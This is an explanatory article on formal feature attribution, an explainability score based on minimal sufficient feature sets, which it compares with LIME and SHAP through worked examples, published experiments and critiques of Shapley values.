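# Formal feature attribution: Alexey Ignatiev's logic-based alternative to SHAP

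## From minimal sufficient sets of features to an importance score

In explainable AI, which studies why machine-learning models behave as they do, feature attribution methods score how important each input feature was to a single prediction. For example, a classifier might assign a person to a class based on features such as education, marital status and working hours. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, estimate the scores from samples of the model's behaviour. Formal feature attribution (FFA) derives them using logic. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if their values alone guarantee the predicted class, and a feature's FFA score is the share of all minimal sufficient explanations of the prediction that contain it. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) proposed the score after Ignatiev and others had worked for several years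 on such explanations one at a time.

Alexey Ignatiev is a Senior Lecturer in the Optimisation research group at Monash University in Melbourne. He works mainly on SAT and SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. He objects that popular explainers look at how a model behaves on sampled inputs, so their explanations carry no guarantee about the inputs they never sampled. In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) use a loan example to show how an explanation can fail to account for a decision. A bank's AI rejects Clive's application and gives his age range and income range as the reasons, but the same AI approved his friend Bessie's loan for exactly the same reasons.

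In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) trained classifiers on five datasets and used a solver to search for inputs that satisfy an explanation but are classified differently. One of the tools they tested was Anchor, which returns a rule, whereas LIME and SHAP return weights. In one example, Anchor gave four conditions to explain why a model classified a pit viper as a reptile: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. On two of the five datasets, more than 99% of Anchor's explanations had such a counterexample, and on two others more than 80% did.

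Those percentages don't measure how often a rule misleads anyone in practice, because a counterexample can lie anywhere in the input space, including at combinations of values that no real case has. The bank story also fits rules better than weights, since a single counterexample can't refute a list of weights. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev nonetheless conclude that non-formal explainers are untenable in high-risk settings. They acknowledge that formal explanations can be too long for people to use and that computing them for neural networks remains hard.

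### How LIME and SHAP arrive at their numbers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME represents the input as a list of components that are either present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It removes random subsets of the components and runs the model on each altered copy. A copy at distance $D$ from the original gets the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, so nearer copies count for more, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then fits a linear model to the weighted results, with a cap on how many components it may use, and takes the coefficients as the importance scores. Ribeiro and colleagues note that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input.

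SHAP starts from game theory. When several players earn a payoff together, the Shapley value of a player is the average amount that the player adds on joining, over all orders in which the players can join. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. The score of feature $i$ for an input $x$ is

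$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\bigr].$$

$F$ is the set of all features and $|F|$ is the number of features. The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that leaves out $i$. The term $f_x(S)$ is the model's expected output when only $x$'s values on the features in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change in that expectation when the value of $i$ is also known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features, it equals 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each $S$ with one member and 1/3 when $S$ contains both of the other features.

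A uniqueness theorem supports the formula. Lundberg and Lee consider all methods that explain an output as a baseline plus one term per feature, and they prove that only Shapley values meet all three of the following conditions. The terms must add up to the model's actual output. A feature that is missing from the input must get zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, the feature's score must not fall. Shapley values are hard to compute exactly, because the number of sets $S$ doubles with each added feature and the expectations depend on how the data are distributed. SHAP therefore approximates them, often by assuming that the features are independent.

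SHAP's numbers thus describe average outputs. Ignatiev's line of work starts instead with the question of which sets of features are enough to guarantee the class.

### Sets that settle a prediction and sets that can overturn it

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) explains predictions using abduction, a form of reasoning that looks for hypotheses from which an observation follows. Here the observation is the prediction, and the hypotheses are the input's feature values. The method's one precondition is that the model can be written as constraints a solver can handle.

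Write $\kappa$ for the classifier, $\mathbb{F}$ for the set of all possible inputs, $\mathbf{v}=(v_1,\dots,v_m)$ for the input in question and $c=\kappa(\mathbf{v})$ for its class. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a subset-minimal set $\mathcal{X}$ of features such that

$$\forall \mathbf{x}\in\mathbb{F}:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal{X}}(x_i=v_i)\Bigr]\rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x})=c.$$

In words, every input that agrees with $\mathbf{v}$ on the features in $\mathcal{X}$ gets the same class as $\mathbf{v}$. "Subset-minimal" means that removing any one feature from the set breaks the guarantee. Another AXp may still have fewer features.

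A contrastive explanation (CXp) is about changing the outcome. It is a subset-minimal set $\mathcal{Y}$ of features such that

$$\exists \mathbf{x}\in\mathbb{F}:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\notin\mathcal{Y}}(x_i=v_i)\Bigr]\wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x})\neq c.$$

So changing only features in $\mathcal{Y}$ can change the class. An AXp explains why the classifier gave this class, and a CXp explains why it didn't give another. Take a classifier with two binary features that outputs 1 when at least one of them is 1. For the input (1, 1), either feature alone guarantees the output, so the AXps are {1} and {2}. Both features must change for the output to be 0, so the only CXp is {1, 2}.

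The two kinds of explanation determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is a hitting set. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the AXps of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. Their proof translates both notions into the theory of contradictory constraints, where Raymond Reiter's work on fault diagnosis in the 1980s had already established the corresponding result.

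Every AXp hits every CXp, meaning that they share at least one feature. If they had no feature in common, fixing the AXp would leave the whole CXp free to vary, and the class could change, which contradicts the AXp's guarantee. Conversely, any set of features that hits every CXp guarantees the class. If it didn't, changing only the features outside the set could change the class, so those features would contain a CXp that the set doesn't hit. The sets that guarantee the class are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the CXps, and the AXps are the minimal ones. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps.

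### Three trees and a prediction of under 50k

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that predicts whether a person earns at least 50k, based on a simplified version of the adult dataset. The model is a boosted tree ensemble. Each of its three decision trees contributes a number, and the sign of the total decides the class. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (Yu, Farr and colleagues, 2024) uses the same model. These are the model's weights.

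| Tree | Condition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Married, school dropout | −0.1569 |
| 1 | Married, any other education | +0.0770 |
| 1 | Not married, relationship "not in family" | −0.1089 |
| 1 | Not married, any other relationship | −0.3167 |
| 2 | At most 40 hours a week, married | −0.0200 |
| 2 | At most 40 hours a week, not married | −0.2404 |
| 2 | More than 40 hours, never married | −0.1245 |
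| 2 | More than 40 hours, any other status | +0.0486 |
| 3 | Doctorate, more than 40 and at most 45 hours | +0.0605 |
| 3 | Doctorate, any other hours | +0.3890 |
| 3 | No doctorate, relationship "own child" | −0.2892 |
| 3 | No doctorate, any other relationship | −0.0580 |

The person is a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works in sales for at most 40 hours a week, and his relationship entry is "not in family". The trees contribute −0.1089, −0.2404 and −0.0580, which add up to −0.4073. This is below zero, so the model predicts under 50k. None of the trees use his sex or occupation, so these features cannot affect the prediction.

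A set of features guarantees this class if, with their values fixed, the highest total that the other features can produce is negative.

With Education and Hours fixed, the total is highest if the person is married. It is then 0.0770 − 0.0200 − 0.0580 = −0.0010, so this pair suffices, but only narrowly. With Education and Status fixed, the total is highest if he works more than 40 hours. It is then −0.1089 + 0.0486 − 0.0580 = −0.1183, so this pair suffices too. Status and Hours together do not suffice. If he had a doctorate and nothing else changed, the total would be −0.1089 − 0.2404 + 0.3890 = +0.0397, which would put him in the higher class.

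The sufficient pairs {Education, Hours} and {Education, Status} are also minimal, so both are AXps. Education alone is not sufficient, because a married person with a bachelor's degree who works more than 40 hours can reach 0.0770 + 0.0486 − 0.0580 = +0.0676. Status and Hours are not sufficient even together, so neither is sufficient alone.

The same sums give the CXps. Changing Education alone can overturn the prediction, as the doctorate shows, so {Education} is a CXp. With Education fixed, Status and Hours must both change to overturn it, so {Status, Hours} is another. The duality confirms that no explanation is missing, because a minimal set that hits both {Education} and {Status, Hours} must contain Education and exactly one of the other two, which gives exactly the two AXps.

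Relationship is in none of these sets, although it appears in two of the three trees. The table shows that the man's value, "Not in family", already gives the highest available weight in every branch where Relationship matters. Any other value would lower the total or leave it unchanged, which can't move the prediction to 50k or more, so Relationship can't be part of the reason the prediction is below 50k.

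### Counting the explanations

A user who asks for an explanation of this prediction could get either AXp, and which one may depend only on how the algorithm searches. An algorithm that starts with all the features and discards whatever it can will end with {Education, Hours} if it tries to discard Status first, and with {Education, Status} if it tries Hours first. Larger models can have far more AXps per prediction. When Ignatiev and colleagues listed every AXp for boosted trees with 50 trees per class, they found an average of 9.4 per person on the full adult dataset and 59.2 per case on a dataset called German.

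FFA uses all of them. If $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of all AXps of a prediction, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{ffa}(i)=\frac{|\{\mathcal{X}\in\mathbb{A} : i\in\mathcal{X}\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|},$$

the number of AXps that contain the feature, divided by the number of AXps. In the income example Education is in both and scores 1. Status and Hours are in one each and score 0.5. Relationship scores 0, although both LIME and SHAP give it some weight on this very prediction. Yu and colleagues count it among the advantages of FFA that a non-expert can understand what the number means, and it is hard to disagree: it's the percentage of the explanations that make use of the feature. Someone does have to find all the explanations first, which is often expensive.

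The definition does not require a learned model. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) apply the same score to finite automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. One of their automata rejects the word "accc". Changing the first letter can get the word accepted, and so can changing the second and fourth together, which is the same pattern as in the income example. The first letter scores 1, the second and fourth each score 0.5, and the third scores 0.

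Cuartas Granada and colleagues call FFA an "unbiased" measure of a feature's influence. That is fair in the sense that the score doesn't favour whichever explanation an algorithm happens to find first. But giving every AXp equal weight is itself a choice. In the income example, {Education, Hours} holds by a margin of 0.0010 and {Education, Status} by more than a hundred times as much, yet they count equally. Raising the +0.0770 in the first tree by 0.002 would break the narrower guarantee. {Education, Status} would then be the only AXp left, so the score of Status would rise from 0.5 to 1 and that of Hours would fall to 0, even though the model's output for this man would not change.

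*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a feature relevant if it occurs in some AXp and irrelevant otherwise. The numerator of FFA is above zero exactly when at least one AXp contains the feature, so a feature is relevant exactly when its score is positive. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, states that a feature is in some AXp if and only if it is in some CXp. A score of 0 therefore also rules the feature out of every minimal way of changing the outcome. This matters for fairness, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give the example of a rejected loan applicant who needs to know whether gender is in any explanation of the decision. A feature scores 1 exactly when it forms a CXp by itself, as Education does here, which means that changing that one feature can be enough to overturn the prediction.

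In between, the numbers depend partly on how long the explanations are. An AXp with $k$ features adds one to the count of each of $k$ features. Adding up the scores of all features therefore gives

$$\sum_{i}\mathrm{ffa}(i)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|}\sum_{\mathcal{X}\in\mathbb{A}}|\mathcal{X}|,$$

which is the average size of an AXp. In the income example that is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and both AXps do have two features. SHAP's scores add up to something quite different, the gap between the model's output for this input and its average output.

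Yu and colleagues raise an objection to their own definition at this point. A feature that turns up in many AXps of size 2 ought arguably to count for more than one that turns up in equally many AXps of size 10, since it carries a larger part of each explanation. FFA treats the two alike. Their remedy is weighted FFA (WFFA), in which an AXp counts as one divided by its size:

$$\mathrm{wffa}(i)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|}\sum_{\mathcal{X}\in\mathbb{A},\ i\in\mathcal{X}}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

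Each AXp now contributes a total of 1, whatever its size, so the weighted scores of a prediction always add up to 1. For the income example they are 0.5 for Education and 0.25 each for Status and Hours, half the unweighted scores, because both AXps contain two features. The weighting changes the relative scores only when AXps differ in size. If a prediction had the AXps {A} and {B, C, D}, FFA would give all four features 0.5, while WFFA would give A 0.5 and the others 1/6 each. WFFA seems to describe this case better, since A is sufficient alone and B is sufficient only together with C and D. In their experiments, though, Yu and colleagues found the two scores almost identical after putting them on a common scale, and they kept the simpler FFA for their main results.

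## Where formal feature attribution and SHAP disagree

In the income example, LIME and SHAP both gave weight to the irrelevant Relationship feature and, as Yu and colleagues point out, did not rank Education as the most important. SHAP only approximates Shapley values, so the approximation could be the cause. But exact Shapley values might also rank the features differently from FFA.

SHAP's approximation of Shapley values can be poor. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared SHAP with exact Shapley values on a class of Boolean circuits for which exact computation is feasible. Even SHAP's ranking of the features almost never matched the exact ranking. The income model is small enough that no approximation is needed.

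### Exact Shapley values for the income example

The figures in this subsection are a new calculation from the published tree weights, not a result from Yu and colleagues. The trees distinguish three cases for each feature:

- Education: school dropout, doctorate or anything else
- Status: married, never married or anything else
- Relationship: "not in family", "own child" or anything else
- Hours: up to 40, over 40 and up to 45, or above 45

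The calculation treats each feature's three cases as equally likely and the features as independent, so all 81 possible inputs are equally likely. The payoff is the share of inputs that the model puts under 50k, the class it predicted for this man. That share is 61/81 with no feature fixed and 1 with all four fixed at his values, so the four Shapley values must add up to the difference, 20/81.

For Relationship, the question is how the share changes when "not in family" joins the features that already have fixed values.

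| Features already fixed | Share before | Share after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61/81 | 17/27 | −10/81 | 1/4 |
| Education | 23/27 | 7/9 | −2/27 | 1/12 |
| Status | 22/27 | 2/3 | −4/27 | 1/12 |
| Hours | 22/27 | 2/3 | −4/27 | 1/12 |
| Education, Status | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Education, Hours | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Status, Hours | 8/9 | 2/3 | −2/9 | 1/12 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

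The weighted sum of the changes is −13/162. The changes are zero in the rows where the fixed features already guarantee the class. Relationship's entire score therefore comes from sets of features that don't guarantee the class, which FFA does not use.

The same procedure gives the other three values. The last column shows the same calculation with a different payoff, the average sum of the tree weights. Its signs are reversed because a lower sum favours the under-50k class.

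| Feature | FFA | Shapley value for the share under 50k | Shapley value for the sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1 | 35/162 ≈ 0.216 | −0.131 |
| Status | 0.5 | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 | −0.102 |
| Hours | 0.5 | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 | −0.131 |
| Relationship | 0 | −13/162 ≈ −0.080 | +0.180 |

When the payoff is the predicted class, Education ranks first, as it does under FFA, but the irrelevant feature has a larger absolute value than two relevant ones. When the payoff is the sum of weights, Relationship has the largest value instead. These calculations involve no sampling, so sampling error can't be the only reason for the disagreement.

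### An irrelevant feature at the top of the ranking

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued against Shapley values in explainable AI mainly because of this kind of disagreement. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a decision tree with four binary features. The tree outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. The example input is (0, 0, 0, 0), for which the tree outputs 0.

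Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees the output whatever the value of feature 1, and changing any one of the three changes the output. The only AXp is therefore {2, 3, 4}, so these features each have an FFA score of 1 and feature 1 has a score of 0. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.1719, while the others have −0.1198 each.

The output is 1 only when feature 1 is 0, so fixing feature 1 at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. Fixing feature 2 at 0 raises the average from 3/16 to 1/4 when no other feature is fixed, but lowers it from 1/2 to 0 when the other three are already fixed. These opposite effects partly cancel in feature 2's Shapley value.

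Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, extend the construction to any number of features from four upwards. They take a function that outputs 1 only when exactly one feature differs from the input being explained, and add a switch that can turn the function off. The switch is irrelevant but always has the largest absolute Shapley value. The gap widens as the number of features grows. For ten ordinary features and a switch, the formula gives about 0.090 for the switch and −0.0095 for each of the others.

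To find out how common such functions are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features on all 16 inputs, just over a million predictions in total. An irrelevant feature had the largest absolute value in 1,664 predictions, or 0.16%, and an irrelevant feature outranked at least one relevant feature in about 10%. Marques-Silva and Huang emphasise the percentages of functions, 1.9% and 61.7% respectively, which are much higher because a function is counted if the problem occurs for any of its 16 inputs.

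The problem also occurs in models that people built for a purpose. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis and a textbook tree for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs (about 20%) in the first tree and 82 of 486 (about 17%) in the second. Those inputs are all the possible combinations of feature values, so the percentages don't measure how often the problem would affect real patients or fruit.

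For one patient, the meningitis tree's prediction has the AXps {age, zone} and {age, vomiting}, where zone records whether the patient lives in a rural, peri-urban or urban area. Zone and vomiting each have a Shapley value of 0.0449. Petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin, are in neither AXp but have a Shapley value of −0.1428, even though this patient has none. For some other patients, having petechiae is enough by itself to guarantee the same class.

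### What a Shapley value means for an irrelevant feature

That last detail suggests a defence of SHAP. The absence of petechiae makes the predicted class less likely, and the negative value reflects this. The same is true of Relationship in the income example. Fixing it at "not in family" cuts the share of people predicted to earn under 50k from 61/81 (75%) to 17/27 (63%). Someone asking how the man's circumstances affected his chances would want to know this fact about the model. FFA can't express it. It gives Relationship a score of 0, the same as his sex, which the model doesn't use at all.

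Marques-Silva and Huang reject the argument that the disagreement comes from the signs of SHAP values, which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. They argue that an irrelevant feature plays no role in either keeping or changing the prediction. They also found 11,776 predictions, 1.1% of the total, in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one with the same sign. Signs therefore account for some of the disagreement but not all of it.

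*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* gives a harder case for SHAP, a model with two binary features. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 3/2 when the second is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. For the input (1, 1), the first feature determines the output and the second has no effect, but the first has a Shapley value of 0 and the second has 0.25.

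Fixing the first feature raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 when nothing else is fixed, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 when the second feature is already fixed. These changes cancel, so the first feature's SHAP value is 0. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the feature didn't matter to the prediction.

Work that SHAP builds on encouraged that reading. Marques-Silva and Huang quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The mathematical rule covers only features that never change the average, whichever other features are fixed. The second feature in the example does change it, so the example doesn't violate the rule. The dispute is over whether "influence" means changing the average or helping to guarantee this particular output.

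Huang and Marques-Silva report a related criticism of their work, that Shapley values and relevance may be different measures. They reply that they can't see what meaning the values could have that wouldn't mislead a human decision-maker. But a Shapley value has an exact meaning, as an average change in expected output, and it misleads people who take it for something else. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* defines "misleading" as failing to respect relevance, and by that definition the counterexamples alone show that Shapley values can mislead. Someone who doesn't accept relevance as the standard has less reason to be convinced.

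Huang and Marques-Silva also appeal to adversarial examples, inputs altered so that the class changes. They prove that the smallest sets of changes never include an irrelevant feature. But a minimal set of features that can be altered to change the class is exactly a CXp, and irrelevant features are by definition in no CXp, so this result doesn't add an independent test.

The same 2026 paper quotes 2025 work defending SHAP, which acknowledges that studies have found limitations in the method but points to its demonstrated effectiveness and to discoveries in leading journals that relied on it. The critics answer that popularity can't establish rigour. They are right that citations don't rebut a counterexample, although a record of useful discoveries is some evidence that SHAP's averages are worth knowing. In their own remedy, the critics keep the Shapley formula but change the payoff from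 the average output to whether a set of features guarantees the class.

FFA doesn't account for how narrowly an AXp guarantees the class, and it also leaves out sets of features that almost guarantee it. In the income example, if Status and Hours are fixed, the model predicts under 50k for eight of the nine remaining inputs. FFA doesn't count the pair as an explanation because the ninth input gets a different prediction.

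### How far apart the rankings are on real data

Yu and colleagues measured the disagreement on 11 datasets common in explainability and fairness research. They trained boosted trees on each, with 25 trees per class, and computed exact FFA for every test case. They did the same for 15 test images from each of three image sets, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels to make finding all the AXps feasible. They also took 500 cases from each of two software projects, Openstack and Qt, where a logistic regression model predicts whether a code change will introduce a defect.

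They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which checks whether two rankings put each pair of features in the same order. The score is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and a score near 0 means that one ranking is almost no help in predicting the other.

In the income example, FFA ranks Education first, Status and Hours equal second, and Relationship last. Ranking the features by the absolute value of their exact Shapley values for the predicted class puts Relationship second. Of the five pairs not tied, three are in the same order in both rankings and two are not, so tau is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2.

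| Data | LIME and FFA | SHAP and FFA |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| appendicitis | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| australian | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| cars | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| compas | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| heart-statlog | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| hungarian | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| lending | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| liver-disorder | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| pima | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| recidivism | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Images, digits 1 and 3 | −0.15 | 0.48 |
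| Images, digits 1 and 7 | −0.33 | 0.47 |
| Images, chest X-rays | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Openstack | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qt | −0.08 | −0.13 |

Across the 11 tabular datasets, the average rank correlation with FFA is 0.02 for SHAP and 0.00 for LIME, so overall their rankings are almost unrelated to FFA's. SHAP comes closer on the images. On full-size images, where two hours of computation gave only an approximate FFA, SHAP scored between 0.24 and 0.42 and LIME between −0.80 and −0.66.

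Yu and colleagues also compared the scores themselves. Because LIME and SHAP scores can be negative, unlike FFA scores, the researchers took absolute values and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. They then summed the differences from FFA over all features. On the tabular data, this total ranged from 1.40 to 4.76 for SHAP and from 1.39 to 5.13 for LIME. The ranking comparison also ignores signs, so a feature that counts strongly against the prediction ranks among SHAP's most important features. If its FFA score is 0, it adds to the measured disagreement.

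The paper calls these differences "error" and describes the LIME and SHAP scores as "quite erroneous". But it measures error against FFA, so FFA has zero error by construction. Kendall's tau is also symmetric, so the same numbers would count against FFA if SHAP were the reference. The paper's conclusion is more careful and starts from the condition "if we agree that FFA is a correct measure of feature attribution". The experiments show that choosing between FFA and SHAP makes a large difference in practice, but they can't show which choice is right.

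### Inputs that never occur

One case from the Compas dataset, which covers criminal defendants, is a reason to hesitate before choosing FFA. The defendant is under 25, has three prior offences and is recorded as African American. The dataset records race as a series of yes/no features, so his entry for "Asian" is 0. The model predicts that he will reoffend within two years. FFA and LIME both rank "Asian = 0" as the most important feature, while SHAP gives it very little weight.

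If each person has one recorded race, "Asian = 0" adds nothing once "African American = 1" is known. But an AXp must guarantee the class for every combination of feature values, including a defendant recorded as both. An explanation may therefore need to include "Asian = 0" only to exclude people who can't exist in the data. We can't tell from the ranking alone how much of the score comes from such cases, because an AXp that leaves "African American" free must also account for defendants who really are Asian.

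Yu and colleagues acknowledge that formal reasoning covers combinations of feature values that "never appear in practice", which makes AXps longer than necessary. LIME and SHAP can also run the model on unrealistic inputs. In *Eliminating the Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2023), Yu, Ignatiev and others address this problem by adding background knowledge to the formal reasoning.

Background knowledge can add explanations as well as change their length. Suppose that, in the income example, nobody whose relationship entry is "not in family" is married. Excluding the impossible inputs keeps both AXps and adds a third, {Education, Relationship}. Because the man has a bachelor's degree and cannot be married, his total can be at most −0.1183, which guarantees the class.

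Education still scores 1, but Status, Hours and Relationship now score 1/3 each, even though LIME and SHAP were wrong to include Relationship by FFA's original standard. Fixing Relationship alone still makes the predicted class less likely, lowering its share from 57/72 of the inputs to 13/18 of those that remain.

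## Other importance scores built on the same explanations

Counting how many AXps contain a feature is only one way to turn a list of AXps into scores, and it is older than FFA. Biradar, Izza and colleagues point out in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) that Marques-Silva, Ignatiev and others used this count in a 2020 paper on naive Bayes classifiers, under the name "hit rate". In February 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva suggested aggregating explanations as an alternative to SHAP. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this as an alternative measure, but Biradar and colleagues say that Huang and Marques-Silva proposed no concrete measure. Biradar and colleagues developed their own scores at the same time as FFA and independently of it, but waited before making them public.

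### Features as voters

Biradar and colleagues borrow from the study of voting power, which is the influence each member of a voting body has. A coalition is winning if it can pass a motion, and minimal winning if removing any one member would make it lose. If the voters are features and passing the motion means guaranteeing the predicted class, the minimal winning coalitions are exactly the AXps.

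Two voting indices then apply directly. The Holler-Packel index counts the minimal winning coalitions that contain a voter, and the Deegan-Packel index weights each of these coalitions by one divided by its size. Applied to AXps, they equal FFA and WFFA multiplied by the number of AXps. The income example has two AXps, so the Holler-Packel scores of Education, Status and Hours are 2, 1 and 1, twice their FFA scores. Biradar and colleagues say that the two pairs of scores "correspond exactly", which is true of the rankings for any one prediction but not of the numbers.

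The difference matters for the axioms. Both voting indices meet three conditions:

- **Minimal monotonicity:** a feature's score can't be lower in one prediction than in another if it has all the same AXps and perhaps more. If its AXps are the same in both, so is its score.
- **Symmetry:** renumbering the features doesn't change their scores.
- **Null feature:** a feature in no AXp scores 0.

A fourth condition, efficiency, sets the total of the scores. Biradar and colleagues prove that, among scores that meet the other three conditions, only the Holler-Packel index adds up to the combined size of all the AXps, and only the Deegan-Packel index adds up to the number of AXps. The choice between them therefore depends on whether an AXp with $k$ features should contribute $k$ points to the total or one, and the theorems give no reason to prefer either.

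They also prove that no scores computed from AXps can meet the three conditions and always add up to 1. Under these requirements, if {A} is the only AXp, A must score 1. If the AXps are {A} and {B} and the model treats the two features alike, each must score 1/2. But {A} is the only AXp containing A in both cases, so monotonicity requires A's score to be the same in both.

WFFA scores always add up to 1, so WFFA must break at least one condition. It breaks monotonicity, because A's score falls from 1 to 1/2. A's FFA score falls in the same way. The uniqueness theorems therefore support the raw voting indices, not FFA and WFFA as Yu and colleagues define them. This doesn't affect how features rank within one prediction, but it does affect comparisons of a feature's scores across predictions.

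Biradar and colleagues add a third score, the Responsibility index, based on a measure of causal strength. A feature's score is one divided by the size of the smallest AXp that contains it. The index's axioms require higher scores for features in smaller AXps and a score of 1 for a feature whose only AXp is itself. They also require that when relevant features are merged into one, the merged feature scores no more than its members did in total. In the income example, Education, Status and Hours all score 1/2, so the index doesn't reflect that Education is in both explanations.

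In a loan example from the same paper, a model approves anyone who has a high enough credit score, has a large enough bank balance, or is over 20 and wants the loan for education. For an applicant who qualifies in all three ways, the AXps are {Credit}, {Bank} and {Age, Purpose}. Biradar and colleagues say Credit is arguably more relevant than Age because it is sufficient alone. The Responsibility and Deegan-Packel indices reflect this difference by giving Credit 1 and Age 1/2, while the Holler-Packel index gives both 1.

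### A test with models that hide their bias

Biradar and colleagues tested the three indices on an attack that Slack and others designed in 2020 to fool LIME and SHAP. The attacker builds a model that checks whether an input looks realistic. If it does, the model uses only race or gender; otherwise it uses harmless features. LIME and SHAP query the model on many unrealistic inputs, so their explanations mostly reflect the harmless behaviour.

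| Data and attack | Explainer under attack | Holler-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas, attack on LIME | 0% | 84.5% | 92.1% |
| Compas, attack on SHAP | 41.6% | 86.7% | 94.6% |
| German Credit, attack on LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit, attack on SHAP | 0% | 87% | 93% |

The percentages show how often each method ranked the sensitive feature first. The Deegan-Packel index did exactly as well as Holler-Packel. The Responsibility index's lead is less meaningful because it produces many ties. On Compas, it also ranked each of the two harmless features first about 60% of the time.

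This is better evidence than the distances from FFA that Yu and colleagues measured, because the model's construction determines the right answer for most inputs. But the attack exploits a known weakness of LIME and SHAP, and Biradar and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to fool scores based on AXps.

### Keeping Shapley's formula and changing the payoff

Marques-Silva and his colleagues took the voting analogy in another direction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, observe that neither FFA nor the indices of Biradar and colleagues are Shapley values, although one of the best-known measures of voting power, the Shapley-Shubik index of 1954, is. They keep the Shapley formula and replace SHAP's average output with a simpler payoff:

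$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the class,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A feature's score is then the share of all orders in which it completes the guarantee. In the income example, Relationship never does, so it scores 0 and we can leave it out of the orders. The guarantee needs Education and either Status or Hours. Education therefore completes it whenever it comes second or third, which happens in four of the six orders. Status completes it only in the order Education, Status, Hours, and Hours only in the order Education, Hours, Status. Education therefore scores 2/3, and Status and Hours score 1/6 each.

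Létoffé and colleagues prove that this repaired score is 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant. If a feature belongs to an AXp, it completes the guarantee when exactly the AXp's other members come before it. Conversely, if adding a feature completes the guarantee, the enlarged set contains an AXp, which must include that feature. They also prove that the scores stay the same if the payoff is instead 1 for sets that contain a CXp.

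Létoffé and colleagues also tried a smaller change to SHAP, using the share of inputs that keep the predicted class as the payoff. On six small decision trees, the original SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the changed version did so for none. They acknowledge that the problem can persist in models with two classes, and it does in the income example, where the new payoff gave Relationship a larger absolute value than Status or Hours.

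Scores from the all-or-nothing payoff are never negative, so, like FFA, they can't show that "not in family" made the prediction less likely. They can also be harder to compute. For one class of Boolean circuits, polynomial-time algorithms exist for ordinary Shapley values, but computing the repaired scores is NP-hard.

### nuSHAP

In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva (2026) describes the indices of Biradar and colleagues as part of a search for alternatives to Shapley values. He argues that the problem was SHAP's payoff, not Shapley values themselves. His group's tool, nuSHAP, estimates the corrected score from random orders of the features. His talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives settings under which an estimate has at least a 98.5% probability of being within 0.0015 of the true score. The talk's reference list includes no work on FFA.

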